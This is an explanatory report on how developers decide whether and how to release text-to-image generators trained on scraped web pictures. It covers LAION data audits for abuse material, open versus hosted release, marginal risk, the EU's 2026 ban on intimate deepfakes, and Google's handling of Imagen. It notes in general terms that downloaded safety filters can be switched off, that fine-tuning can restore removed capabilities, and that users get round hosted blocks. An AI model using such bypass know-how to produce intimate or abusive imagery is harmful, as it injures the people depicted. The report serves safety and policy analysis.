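# Release decisions for image generators trained on scraped internet data: limiting access, limiting capabilities, or building differently

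## How image generators learn from scraped pictures, and what a developer can release

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large collection of captioned pictures. The largest collections are scraped, meaning that software collects the pictures and captions from web pages, usually without asking the people who made the pictures or appear in them. Training produces weights, the numbers the network has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the generator, so release decisions are mostly about the weights.

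A developer can predict many of the harms before release. Some people will use the generator to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is nude or sexual pictures of an identifiable person who did not agree to them. Others will make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is sexual pictures of people under 18. The generator will also cause harm that nobody intends, by repeating stereotypes common in web pictures and occasionally reproducing a training picture almost exactly. The amount of harm is harder to predict. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the misuse of AI for scams, blackmail and intimate imagery well documented, but they find little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

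A developer has four options. It can decide not to build the generator. It can build it and limit who gets access, and to what. It can try to remove the harmful capabilities, either by taking pictures out of the training data or by altering the trained network. Or it can build the generator differently from the start, for instance by training it on pictures whose owners have licensed them. How much each option achieves depends on how a generator acquires its abilities.

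### Learning to remove noise

Most present-day generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture matching a text, step by step. The training task is simpler than the results suggest. The developer's program takes a picture, mixes random noise into it, and has the network guess the clean picture from the noisy one and the caption. It then compares the guess with the original, adjusts the weights so that the next guess would come out slightly closer, and moves on to another picture. For Imagen, a generator that Google built in 2022, Saharia, Chan and colleagues, in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, wrote the quantity that training makes as small as possible like this:

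E [ w_t · ‖ x̂_θ(α_t x + σ_t ε, c) − x ‖² ]

Here x is the picture, c its caption and ε the random noise. The number t, drawn at random between 0 and 1, sets how much noise is added, and α_t and σ_t are the resulting shares of picture and noise. x̂_θ is the guess made by the network with weights θ. The double bars give the squared difference between guess and original, w_t makes some noise levels count for more, and E is the average over all pictures, captions and noise. The network only has to tidy up detail when there is little noise, but when there is a lot, hardly any of the picture remains and the caption is the best clue to what belongs there. The network therefore learns to connect words with content at high noise levels.

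To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, asks the network for a guess, moves part of the way towards it and repeats with less noise each time. One further device makes the text count for more. In about a tenth of the training steps Saharia and colleagues blanked out the caption, so that the same network learned to work with and without a text. At generation time the program computes both estimates of the noise in the current picture z and combines them:

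ε̃(z, c) = w · ε(z, c) + (1 − w) · ε(z)

When w = 1, the captionless estimate cancels out. Raising w above 1 exaggerates the difference the text makes, so the picture follows the request more closely. If w is too high, the colours become garish and the picture looks unnatural.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) lists three parts of an image generator. A text encoder turns the user's words into numbers that steer the picture, an autoencoder compresses and decompresses pictures, and a denoising network removes the noise. Developers usually train only the denoising network from scratch and take the other two ready-made, with their weights frozen. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (MOSI.AI, 2026) describes a recent open-weight generator that follows this pattern. It combines a new denoising network of 5 billion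 weights with an existing language model of 9 billion, which processes the request, and an existing autoencoder.

Imagen borrowed a text encoder that had been trained only on text, yet enlarging it improved the quality of the pictures and their match to the request much more than enlarging the image network did. *Lens* (2026) reports that, with a strong enough language model as encoder, a generator trained only on English captions can handle requests in other languages. The encoder's contribution matters to a developer who plans to remove capabilities, because deleting pictures from the training set does not change a frozen text encoder.

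### Why developers scrape

Training an image generator takes more pictures than any hand-labelled collection can supply. Imagen's base network trained for 2.5 million steps with 2,048 pictures in each, or about 5 billion pictures counting repeats. Google had about 860 million captioned pictures, so each was used roughly six times. MS-COCO, a standard collection captioned by hand, has 330,000. On the same schedule, each of its pictures would have been used about 15,000 times, which makes the model more likely to copy them.

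There was also evidence that a large quantity of data could make up for careless collection. OpenAI trained CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits a picture, on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP then named the objects in a standard test set with 76.2% accuracy without training on that set, while the best earlier result under the same condition was 11.5%. OpenAI did not publish the pairs. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how a similar collection was scraped for public release.

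They began with Common Crawl, a public archive whose recent snapshots each cover about 3 billion web pages. Their software searched the pages for pictures with alt-text, the short description that a screen reader speaks aloud or a browser shows when the picture fails to load, and used that text as the caption. It discarded very short texts and very small files, then used CLIP to score how well each remaining text matched its picture. English pairs had to score at least 0.28 and all others at least 0.26. Of 50 billion candidates, 5.85 billion remained, 2.32 billion of them with English text.

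The collection is too large for anyone to have checked every pair. The CLIP score tests only whether a description is accurate, so a private photograph with an accurate caption passes easily, even if the person in it would not want it there. Schuhmann and colleagues filtered for illegal content, but they tagged other sexual pictures (about 3% of the total) and left them in, and they warned that automatic filters miss harmful images. They recommended the collection for academic research only and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation. Their paper already lists the first Stable Diffusion, a publicly available generator, among the models trained on parts of it.

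Developers still train image generators on scraped pictures. MOSI.AI drew on a successor of the LAION collection and other public sets, and reduced about 5 billion pictures to 3 billion by removing duplicates and AI-generated images. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) used 137 million image-text pairs, mostly filtered from LAION's English set and a similar collection, COYO-700M. Both teams distrust alt-text and have another AI model write most of the captions. The gap between 137 million and 3 billion suggests that developers have some choice in how many pictures they use and don't strictly need billions.

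### Composition

Diffusion models are capable of composition, which means they can combine two things that appeared only separately in their training data. Deleting forbidden pictures from that data therefore may not stop a model from generating similar ones.

It is hard to show that a generator can draw a combination it never saw in training, because few developers publish their training data. Generators can draw a cat eating sushi with chopsticks, for example, but a similar picture may already have been on the web. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) therefore took a generator trained on 50 million pictures from the photo site Flickr and searched their captions. The search found a cat eating sushi, painted on a wall, but no cow jumping over a candlestick. Two captions mentioned both a cow and a candlestick, but neither described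 that scene; one was for a page of old crests that showed the two separately. The generator still produced some plausible pictures of a cow jumping over a candlestick. Bradley calls this evidence preliminary and far from conclusive, and a caption search can miss a picture whose caption doesn't mention the cow.

Experiments on simple shapes give firmer results, because researchers control exactly what is in the training data. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small diffusion models on large or small, red or blue circles and triangles, and held back some of the eight combinations. To draw an unseen combination, the model must get shape, colour and size right together, so its score is the product of its scores on all three. When each of those rises from 50% to 90%, the product rises from 12.5% to 73%. This is why the ability to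 draw unseen combinations appears rather suddenly during training, after a long stretch in which it seems to be missing.

Image generators also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Okawa and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced lizards and goldfish in novel colours but failed to recolour a panda. It tinted the background or the lighting instead, probably because the pandas in its training data all have the same colours.

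Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured how much a model has to see in training before it can draw combinations it hasn't seen. They used 32 pairs, made from four shapes and eight colours. A model that had seen 11 of the pairs drew the right shape in 93% of its attempts at unseen pairs, and the right colour in 94%. With three quarters of the pairs in training, it made no mistakes. Models were much worse at combining other skills. When they had to combine a shape with a number of objects, they got the shape right only about a tenth of the time, even with three quarters of the combinations in training. The models also couldn't go far beyond the range of their training. One that had learned circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw them at 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above.

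When the number of pictures was fixed, models benefited from seeing more combinations but not from seeing more examples of the same ones. This variety may better explain what developers gain from scraping, since the web supplies pairings that nobody would think to commission. Sethi and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply to natural images.

Creţu and colleagues point out that the United States definition of CSAM has two components, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A general scraped collection can contain lawful pictures of children and lawful pictures of adult sexual conduct, so a generator trained on it may be able to combine the two even if the developer deleted every abusive picture. The same holds for NCII, where the training data need not contain any intimate picture of the victim. To prevent such combinations, the developer has to remove one of the components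 entirely, along with much that users want for good reasons. Generators can combine things they learned separately, but they do so unevenly. Nobody can yet predict from a list of training pictures which combinations a large generator will manage, so a developer who has filtered the data still has to test the model.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of new pictures, can restore an ability that the developer removed. It needs far less data and computing than the original training, but it requires the model's weights unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

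### Levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release into six levels, ordered by how much outsiders receive, instead of the usual two, open and closed. Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | Everything |
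| Staged | A smaller or restricted version first, more later | The timing, unless the weights leak |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Filters, user accounts, withdrawal of access |
| Cloud or API | A connection for other people's software, sometimes with fine-tuning | The same, with usage records and limits on the number of requests |
| Downloadable | The weights | Licence terms, and changes made to the weights before release |
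| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | Very little; outsiders can rebuild the model |

Imagen began at the top of this table. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 started as a hosted model and added an API seven months later. The middle levels can be open to the public or gated, with the developer choosing who gets access. Gating works fairly well on a hosted model, where the developer can revoke an account, but it is unreliable for downloads because one recipient can pass the file on to the next. Staged release has the same weakness. The weights of the first Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

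The biggest difference in the table is between offering a model through an API and letting people download it. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, where the developer can run a safety filter, a separate program that blocks forbidden requests or finished pictures. Users cannot remove this filter, but it has faults. Solaiman notes that it may be unable to tell consensual from non-consensual content, and that Stable Diffusion's filter caught mainly sexual pictures and let gore through. Someone who downloads the weights can switch off the filter that came with them, and the generator will work just as well.

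Changes the developer made to the weights themselves remain in every downloaded copy. If a model never learned a concept, the recipient has to do some work, usually fine-tuning, to add it. For open weights, then, removing capabilities and building differently are the only technical protections that stay with the model. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot see what people do with their own copies, and going to court takes time and money. The developer also cannot recall copies if a new form of abuse appears later.

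Keeping a model closed has drawbacks too, and Solaiman gives them equal weight. Outsiders can examine a downloadable model far more thoroughly than a hosted one, and only the company that built a fully closed model can research its faults. Closed release also concentrates power in the few firms that can afford to train large systems.

*Beyond Release*, a later paper by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), adds that publishing a model's files does not by itself make the model usable. Running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight language model, on one's own hardware requires at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. Hardware cost is a much smaller barrier for image generators. MOSI.AI's generator and its text encoder, for example, together have about a thirtieth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. Skill is not much of a barrier either. Solaiman and colleagues cite applications that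 give image generators a simple interface, which people have used to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Both the users and the victims have included minors.

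## Judging which harms are foreseeable

Before choosing filters or access rules, a developer needs to estimate the harm its generator would do. It can do this in four steps: audit the training data, list the harms, look up what people did with earlier generators, and work out what harm one more generator would add. None of this requires a finished model, so the developer can do it before spending much on the project. The estimate also matters legally in the European Union, where since 2 December 2026 nobody may put an image generator on the market if sexual fakes of real people are a foreseeable result and the safeguards are inadequate.

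### Auditing the data

Researchers audit a collection of this size by searching it, scoring it with software or comparing it with lists of known material. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched LAION-400M, the 400-million-pair forerunner of LAION-5B. Searches for ordinary words for women and ethnic groups returned pornography, and the researchers also found depictions of rape, racial slurs and crude stereotypes. They also tested CLIP, the network used to filter the pairs in the collection. For a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, CLIP scored a caption about a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit higher than one about an astronaut, so a filter like this can keep a sexist description and discard an accurate one.

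Searching a collection can show that it contains something, but not how common it is. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane and other colleagues ran a hate-speech classifier over captions from LAION-400M and from the English part of LAION-5B. Scraping more data had not lowered the rate of hateful captions, which was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection.

CSAM requires a different method, because an auditor who looks at it may be committing a crime. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory avoided this problem in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023). LAION distributes links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves, along with captions and an automatic score for how likely each picture is to be unsafe. Thiel passed links with very high scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that converts each picture to a numerical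 fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. He then searched the collection for entries similar to the matches. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

That is about one entry in 1.8 million, and the true number is certainly higher, because many links were already dead, fingerprint lists contain only previously reported material, and an audit that starts from the unsafe score misses any image the score failed to flag. Thiel wrote that a generator capable of composition may not need to train on such pictures to produce them, though they probably still had some influence.

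Counting the lawful images that a model could draw on to produce harmful ones is therefore at least as useful for predicting what it will do. In 2024, Human Rights Watch found 170 photographs of Brazilian children and 190 of Australian children in LAION-5B, many of them family pictures, after examining less than 0.0001% of the dataset in each case. Its researchers did not draw a random sample, so the figures can't be scaled up to the whole dataset, but such pictures are evidently not rare.

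LAION withdrew its collections in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs, in August 2024. To clean it, LAION compared its links and fingerprints with lists from child-protection organisations, among them the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report. The new version does not change old copies of the dataset or models that developers had already trained.

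In October 2025 the Canadian Centre reported about 680 known or suspected abuse images in another dataset, NudeNet, which has more than 700,000 pictures and is used by researchers to train nudity detectors. A developer can therefore acquire illegal material through the data for its safety filter. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data it had gathered for AI training. Amazon said it removed them before training and had set its scan to over-flag, so many of the items were probably harmless. Scanning before training is feasible even at the largest scale, at least for a company with Amazon's resources.

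### What people did with earlier generators

Some harms on a developer's list require a user with bad intentions, but stereotyped output occurs in ordinary use, which makes it the easiest to predict. When Bloomberg's reporters had Stable Diffusion draw people in various occupations in 2023, about 3% of the judges it drew were women, compared with 34% of judges in the United States. A developer that trains on similar pictures and changes nothing should expect a similar result.

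Deliberate misuse is harder to count. The figure campaigners quote most comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of suspected child exploitation from online companies in the United States. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, and to more than a million in 2025. These include reports that don't involve generated images, such as those about a text conversation or a user who uploaded an existing abuse picture to an AI service. According to Bloomberg, the great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's scan of its training data. The jump to a million is therefore evidence about what scraped collections contain, and shows very little about how much abuse material people generate.

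The Internet Watch Foundation counts only items that its analysts have looked at and judged illegal under British law. In 2024 it confirmed AI-generated material in 245 reports, up from 51 the year before. Those 245 reports included 7,644 images. In 2025 it confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024. These figures leave out anything that nobody found or reported, including whatever people make and keep on their own computers.

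Surveys can find cases that are never reported. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and published the results in 2025. About one in seventeen said that somebody had made fake nudes of them, and one in eight said they knew a victim. Survey answers have weaknesses too, but a harm that occurs at this rate is not a remote possibility.

Harm to public figures is easier to trace. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women, or about one in six women members. The sites hosted manipulated pictures of eight members, all women. For 22 members, the researchers found pages that put a portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool,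 a program that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Many of the remaining hits were search-engine entries for pages that might have disappeared or might never have held a picture. Only the eight are therefore confirmed victims, and the figure of 50 is better read as an indication of who is exposed.

With these counts available, a developer can't defend itself by saying it couldn't have known what kind of harm to expect. But even taken together, the counts aren't enough to reliably estimate how many people its own model would harm.

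### What one more generator would add

A new generator arrives in a world that already has others. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a sequence of questions, which in plain words run roughly as follows:

1. Who would use the model to do what, and to whom?
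2. How much of this harm happens already, without the model?
3. What defences against it exist?
4. What evidence is there that the model would make the harm more common or more severe, given those defences?
5. How easily could the defences adapt?
6. Which assumptions does the answer depend on, and how uncertain are they?

One example of a harm to assess is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), for a developer about to publish the weights of a photorealistic generator. A typical offender would be a classmate or former partner with a portrait of the victim from social media. The existing harm is large. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) cites an analysis in which ten leading nudification sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026. The defences act late, since most involve removing a picture after the victim has found it.

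Most cases depend on the answer to the fourth question, which varies by model. A model adds little if it is no more realistic and no easier to run than the generators people can already download. It adds more if it preserves a real person's face better or is the first of its quality to run on an ordinary computer. As for adaptation, the developer cannot recall the weights, and many of the sites that would use them are small and offshore. The weakest assumption is probably about take-up, because the developer has to guess how many site operators would switch to its model.

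This way of reasoning stops people from blaming a release for harm that would have occurred anyway, and from giving up the benefits of an open model for no gain in safety. But it can also excuse each release in a series whose combined effect is large. If each of ten successive releases makes a convincing fake 10% cheaper to produce than the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its model changed little, even though the price has fallen by 65% after the tenth (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The comparison also favors a developer that releases after a reckless competitor, because the competitor's model has become part of the baseline.

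One solution is to set the baseline at a fixed date and measure the combined risk of all later releases against it. Another is to exclude unlawful tools from the baseline, although this makes the estimate less realistic while those tools remain online. Neither is fully satisfactory. Although marginal risk is a sound way to predict the effect of a single decision, it is a poor way to judge the conduct of an industry whose members all use it.

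### The European test

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as EU criminal law defines it, whether or not the material shows an identifiable child.

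Read alone, these points would forbid almost every capable generator. A new paragraph, 1a, narrows them. It forbids a provider, roughly the company that brings a system to market, to release the system in two cases. One is that such output is the system's intended purpose, as with a nudification app. The other is the one that concerns general image generators, and it has several conditions, all of which must hold:

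- The output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions.
- Getting that output does not require "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that comes to light.

Because training is on the list, a data audit could be evidence. A developer that found both nudes and portraits of real people in its data can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the combination. Skipping the audit is unlikely to help, since the test is what a developer could reasonably have foreseen, not what it knew. The word "reproducible" protects a developer whose model produces a single anomalous picture that nobody can generate again.

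Paragraph 1a contains no marginal-risk defence, so a developer cannot escape the ban by showing that other generators do the same. Other developers' practices matter only in judging whether safeguards are adequate, because under recital 12 adequacy depends partly on the state of the art. The recital's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, blocking requests and acting on complaints. The safeguards must also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output, even when users try foreseeable ways to get around them.

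The recital's phrase "sufficiently reduce" sounds more lenient than the article, which requires safeguards that reliably prevent the output. Recitals, which give the legislature's reasons, are not binding on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online edition of the text, explains, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Köver (2026) points out in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of a person, but that users can get round the blocks. If "reliably" meant "without exception", these companies would be breaking the law despite their safeguards.

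The other recitals from 10 to 16 explain the reasons for the ban and its limits. The European Union treats intimate fakes as sexual violence, mainly against women, and wants providers to know when their duties apply. It argues that the ban restricts free expression and business only narrowly, because point (ba) covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. The ban does not cover cartoonish bodies, nudes of no identifiable person, or medical images with the patient's consent. It also does not cover enhancing an existing intimate picture, such as by changing the background, as long as the change exposes nothing more. A provider whose product is meant for intimate pictures of real people needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. Developers may still build technical capabilities, since the ban on providers applies only when they put a system on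 the market or into service, and recital 13 allows for lawful testing. The ban does not prevent criminal prosecution, but nobody may be punished twice for the same conduct, and victims keep their remedies under national law.

The ban covers deployers, who use a system made by someone else, only if they set out to make the forbidden material. Another part of the AI Act excludes purely private, non-professional use from its duties for deployers, so a teenager who fakes a picture of a classmate has to answer to national criminal law instead.

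### Does a short fine-tuning count as significant?

For open-weight models, much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from Article 5. Suppose a developer removes nudity from its training data and publishes the weights, and someone else restores the ability to generate it with brief fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning is a significant modification, Article 5's ban doesn't apply to the original developer. Otherwise, the developer needs safeguards that survive fine-tuning, a requirement few open generators could meet.

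Neither Article 5 nor recital 12 defines the phrase, which can reasonably be read in two ways. The modification is significant if judged by its effect, because it changes the weights and gives the model an ability it lacked, but arguably not if judged by effort, because the work takes little time and money. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use a measure of effort. They suggest treating a person who modifies such a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. A short fine-tuning takes far less. But those guidelines determine who must document a model, not who should have prevented abuse.

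According to Köver, under the new rules anyone who strips the protections from an open model has created a new system and is liable for it. That seems right about the modifier, but it does not by itself release the original developer, since two companies can each have put a prohibited system on the market. Köver also reports the worry behind the lenient reading, a warning from the German civil-society group AlgorithmWatch that liability for every conceivable misuse of an open model would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few large firms that already dominate it.

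Recital 12 gives open-weight developers some relief after release, because corrective measures need only be reasonable for the way the provider distributed the system, with open-source releases given as an example. Developers have less leeway before release. Switching off a separate safety filter leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer that relies only on such a filter would struggle to argue that removing it is a significant modification. It is less clear whether fine-tuning counts as one, and a careful developer would not base a release decision on the assumption that it does.

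The European Commission may provide an answer. It has published draft guidelines on both prohibitions and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the higher figure applies to most companies, including firms just above the small-business limit, and the lower one to small and medium-sized businesses. A company with a turnover of €1 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €70 million, and a start-up with €2 million risks up to €140,000. For a small team with a popular open model, the threat of losing the European market may matter more than the fine.

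National authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, share enforcement. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI systems embedded in the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. One of them, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, received more than 40 new staff positions for its work under the Act, according to Köver. People can also complain to the authorities or, as the Commission notes, go directly to court. INHOPE, a network of hotlines that take reports of abuse material, adds in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that the law applies to foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU. It stresses that banning a system does not remove any of the pictures already in circulation.

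NewsIreland.EU reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still reachable in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to be gone. It was too early to judge enforcement, but these sites are the easy case legally because they exist to make forbidden pictures. If the authorities cannot reach anonymous operators abroad, the ban will most affect developers they can identify and penalize. The Commission has started with intermediaries, asking Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services.

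Before the ban applied, Shultz and colleagues wanted it to also cover pages that send visitors to nudification tools and the misuse of open-weight models. They also proposed duties of care for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, because even offshore sites depend on them. That would put less of the burden on model developers, who have the least control once the weights are released.

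### Duties in Britain and the United States

British law addresses these tools through criminal offences. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gives police guidance on new offences covering tools that create or share fake intimate images. The government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 also proposed making it a crime to possess, make or supply an image generator made or adapted for producing CSAM. Such an offence depends on the tool's purpose, so it would be harder to apply to a general generator with poor safeguards than the European ban would be.

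American federal law puts its main duties on services that carry images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Online service providers must also report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know of it, but they do not have to look for it. Neither duty requires a generator's developer to foresee what its users will make.

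## Not building the model, or building it and keeping it back

A developer that expects serious harm from its generator can decide not to train the model, train it but keep it in-house, or release it without the most worrying function. These choices prevent different harms, though people tend to call any of them "not releasing".

Not training the model is the only choice that avoids harm done during development, such as copying strangers' photographs into a training set without asking them. It also leaves no weights for someone to steal or a later manager to release. A developer that trains the model but keeps it back can still learn from it and can decide to release it later. Releasing the model without a certain function gives the public much of the benefit, though this works best on a hosted model.

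Google trained Imagen but initially kept it back. About half a year later, it opened a version that could draw only cities and monsters.

### Google's decision in 2022

In May 2022 Google published a paper on Imagen and a website with sample pictures, but released no code or public demo. Saharia and colleagues explained that they withheld these because people could use such generators for harassment and misinformation. They also saw value in letting outsiders audit the model, and promised to work on a framework for weighing this against the risks of open access.

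Most of their explanation concerned the training data. About 400 million of Imagen's 860 million training pairs came from LAION-400M, where an audit by Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had found pornography and racial slurs. Google had filtered only part of its data for such material, and Saharia and colleagues cited the audit as a reason to judge Imagen unsuitable for public use. They also raised concerns about consent. The text encoder was another source of bias because it had learned from uncurated web text.

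Google also held Imagen back partly because it wasn't ready for release. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It was also worse at drawing people than other subjects. Raters who compared an Imagen picture with a real photograph chose Imagen's as the more realistic about 39% of the time, and about 44% of the time once the researchers had removed pictures of people. Google listed this weakness among its reasons for not releasing the model.

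Google Research wrote on its *Imagen* website that it would not release the model for public use "without further safeguards in place". It did not say which safeguards would be enough or who would judge them.

### How Imagen reached the public

On 2 November 2022 Google previewed an Imagen demo for AI Test Kitchen, an app where the public could try the company's experimental models. 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022) describes a demo with two parts, one for creating a city and the other for creating a monster. Gizmodo called the uses extremely limited. The limits were intentional and left little room for pictures of real people.

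By then Google had competition. Creative Bloq described the field as dominated by DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and said Microsoft and Meta were also preparing tools.

Google later opened full image generation to the public, but only as a hosted model. The best-documented version is Imagen 3, which Google offered through its Gemini app and its cloud service. *Imagen 3* (Google's Imagen 3 team, 2024) gives enough detail to compare the release with what Google had asked for two years earlier.

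| What Google wanted in 2022 | What it reported in 2024 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Further safeguards | Filters on training data and finished pictures, a watermark, safety tests by a separate team | Largely, but Google published no rates of forbidden output |
| Care over the contents of the training data | Removal of unsafe pictures, near-duplicates, and captions containing personal information | Partly; Google did not name its sources |
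| An answer to the problem of consent | Nothing | No evidence of it |
| Less stereotyped output | Smaller skews than in Imagen 2 | Partly |
| Outside auditing without open access | Paid expert groups that designed their own tests | Partly; the groups reported to Google |

To measure stereotypes, the Imagen 3 team generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions. Software or raters then sorted the people by apparent age, gender and skin tone. On a ten-shade scale, 59% of the people Imagen 3 generated fell into the three lightest shades and 0.3% into the two darkest. For Imagen 2, the share in the three lightest had been 71%. Women made up 36% of the people whose gender was clear, up from 30%. These are improvements, but Google compared Imagen 3 with its immediate predecessor, so the figures don't show how much its image generators had improved since 2022.

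The data is harder to judge. Some captions came from alt-text, which suggests that Google was still taking at least some pictures from web pages. Removing personal information from a caption gives the person in the picture some protection, but that person still hasn't agreed to the picture being used.

Google's basis for comparison had also changed. When it tested whether Imagen 3 would help with fraud or with fooling image-recognition systems, it found no dangerous capability beyond those of existing tools, such as open-source generators. This marginal-risk reasoning would have been less reassuring in May 2022, because fewer such tools existed then.

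Google did much of what it had promised on safeguards and never made the weights public, but it released the model without showing that it had dealt with consent. How much competition hastened the decision can only be inferred. The timing could reflect a wait until the safeguards were ready, or pressure from competitors to stop waiting. Google has since moved to image models built on Gemini, its general AI system, and presents them on Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page.

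Such returns are common. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked for AI systems that organisations had abandoned, but had to exclude many because they had come back. The recruitment firm HireVue, for example, dropped facial analysis from its screening software and kept the rest. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions under which they would revisit a shelved project. For an image generator, a useful condition would be one that an outsider can check, such as a maximum rate of forbidden pictures in a test that the developer doesn't run itself. Google's 2022 conditions contained no such number, so Google could decide for itself when it had met them.

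### The case for not building

The argument for leaving a technology unbuilt is older than image generators. Baumer and Silberman (2011), in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, addressed researchers who design computer systems for everyday use. They proposed that designers ask three questions, which in plain words are:

1. Would a low-tech or no-tech approach work equally well?
2. Might the technology do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve?
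3. Does it solve a version of the problem that suits a computer, and leave the real problem alone?

The examples are modest. One is a proposal to put temperature sensors in a vegetable garden to find the warm spots for tomatoes. Gardeners have found these spots without sensors for centuries, and a beginner could ask a neighbour. Doing without sensors also avoids having to dispose of them when they break.

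An image generator does better on some of these questions than on others. Illustrators and picture libraries already meet many of the same needs, but not for someone who has no budget and wants an odd picture in ten seconds. The question about harm is the most serious. It is also the hardest to apply, because a general generator isn't meant to improve any one situation, so the developer has to compare known kinds of harm with an open-ended list of uses. Baumer and Silberman did not want designers to give up, and they headed one of their closing recommendations "Don't Stop Building".

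In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, prepared for a January 2020 plenary session at the main research conference on fairness in computing (now called FAccT), Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) asked who gets to refuse a project. They noted that an engineer or student who objects typically has no say, because someone more senior decides. They also asked whether people who call for a moratorium want to end a technology or only pause it until there are rules. Google's decision on Imagen was plainly a pause. In the July keynote *What I Won't Build*, Tatman (2020) argued that asking whether a system should exist at all matters more than evening out its accuracy across groups.

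The arguments specific to image generators come from critics of scraped datasets. Saharia and colleagues cite audits of LAION and work on consent, including MegaPixels, Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace's project on the origins and later uses of biometric datasets.

The case rests on three premises. Some of the harm falls on people who gain nothing from the generator, such as a pupil whose classmates make a fake nude of her. The harm cannot be undone, because nobody can recall every copy of a picture. And the victims never agreed to the risk, just as the people in the training pictures never agreed to be included. Someone who accepts these premises can reject the usual method of adding up benefits and harms, on the grounds that the pleasure of a million users does not compensate the pupil.

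An absolute rule against building tools that people will use to humiliate others would also have forbidden cameras and photo-editing software, which people have used that way for as long as they have existed. A defender of not building the model therefore needs a further reason, such as that the harm is unusually easy to inflict, or that the developer could provide most of the benefit more safely, for instance by training on licensed pictures.

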